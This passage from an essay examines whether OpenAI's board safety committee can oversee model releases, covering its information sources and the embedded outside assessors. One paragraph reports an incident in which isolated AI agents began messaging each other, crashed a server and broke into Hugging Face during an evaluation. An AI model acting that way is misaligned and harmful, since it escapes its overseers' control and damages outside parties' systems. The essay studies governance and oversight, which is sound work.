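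Three of the committee's five votes would be enough to halt a release. Directors who want to stop a launch will choose that route, so the reversal right may stay unused even if they are willing to confront Leadership. The test of the right would be a decision that the committee may not be able to change on its own, such as keeping a released model in service.

### What the directors can see

A more serious objection is that the directors may not know when to act. They depend on management for most of their information, and management can be mistaken or misleading.

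*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition for the Musk trial that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no. This is the account of one interested witness, since Murati now runs a rival company, and it concerns an internal review body rather than OpenAI's board of directors. But Murati worked at OpenAI full time and could ask the lawyers herself. An outside director who hears a similar assurance in a briefing has less chance of discovering that it is wrong.

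During the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, management did not understand what was happening either. Not For Private Gain traces the incident to 12 May, when AI agents inside OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

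The directors could have objected to restarting those tests if they had known about the earlier signs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the SSC. The company has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, which is sensible but comes after the important decisions were made.

Kolter's testimony is again the best reply, because it shows that the committee does not simply accept what it receives, but asks for more data and can hold up a model until the data arrives. This works well when a model is coming up for release and the committee has a file to question, but badly when an internal test has not been mentioned to the committee.

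Employees can also go to the committee. In October 2026 three dismissed safety researchers addressed a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The letter shows that insiders regarded the committee as responsible for oversight, but not how well the committee carries it out.

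The committee's members are part-time directors and may have no staff. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He said its new powers might be a "really big deal" or just "words on paper". He also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's 2026 report, which found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI could lend the committee staff without announcing it, but they would still work for the company they were helping to oversee.

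### The embedded assessors as a new source

In November 2026 the committee gained a source of information outside OpenAI's management. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would send people to work inside the company and examine its models and safeguards.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assessment terms most useful to the directors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive the complete, unredacted findings. OpenAI can request redactions in the public version, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The directors should therefore see evidence that the public will not, about unreleased models whose launch they could still stop. Transluce can take disputes over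 access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and it can also approach the committee directly.

This improves on the 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, which does not require anyone to send the committee outside findings. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so the committee will probably not receive the full findings before mid-January 2027. The findings will cover the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. This is valuable background, but it will not determine whether a particular model is ready.

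The other assessors might tell the directors more about specific models if their findings reach the committee. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is less likely to give the committee an independent view.

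Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

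This restriction matters more to the directors than the redactions do, because they can already demand any report they know about. An assessor could help them most by hearing concerns that were left out of reports, but employees may be reluctant to share those concerns if the company has to be told first.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge of employee-like access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce has a way to escalate concerns, but its pilot lasts only six weeks. If OpenAI finishes a model after the pilots end, the model could come before the committee without any embedded assessor having examined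 it.
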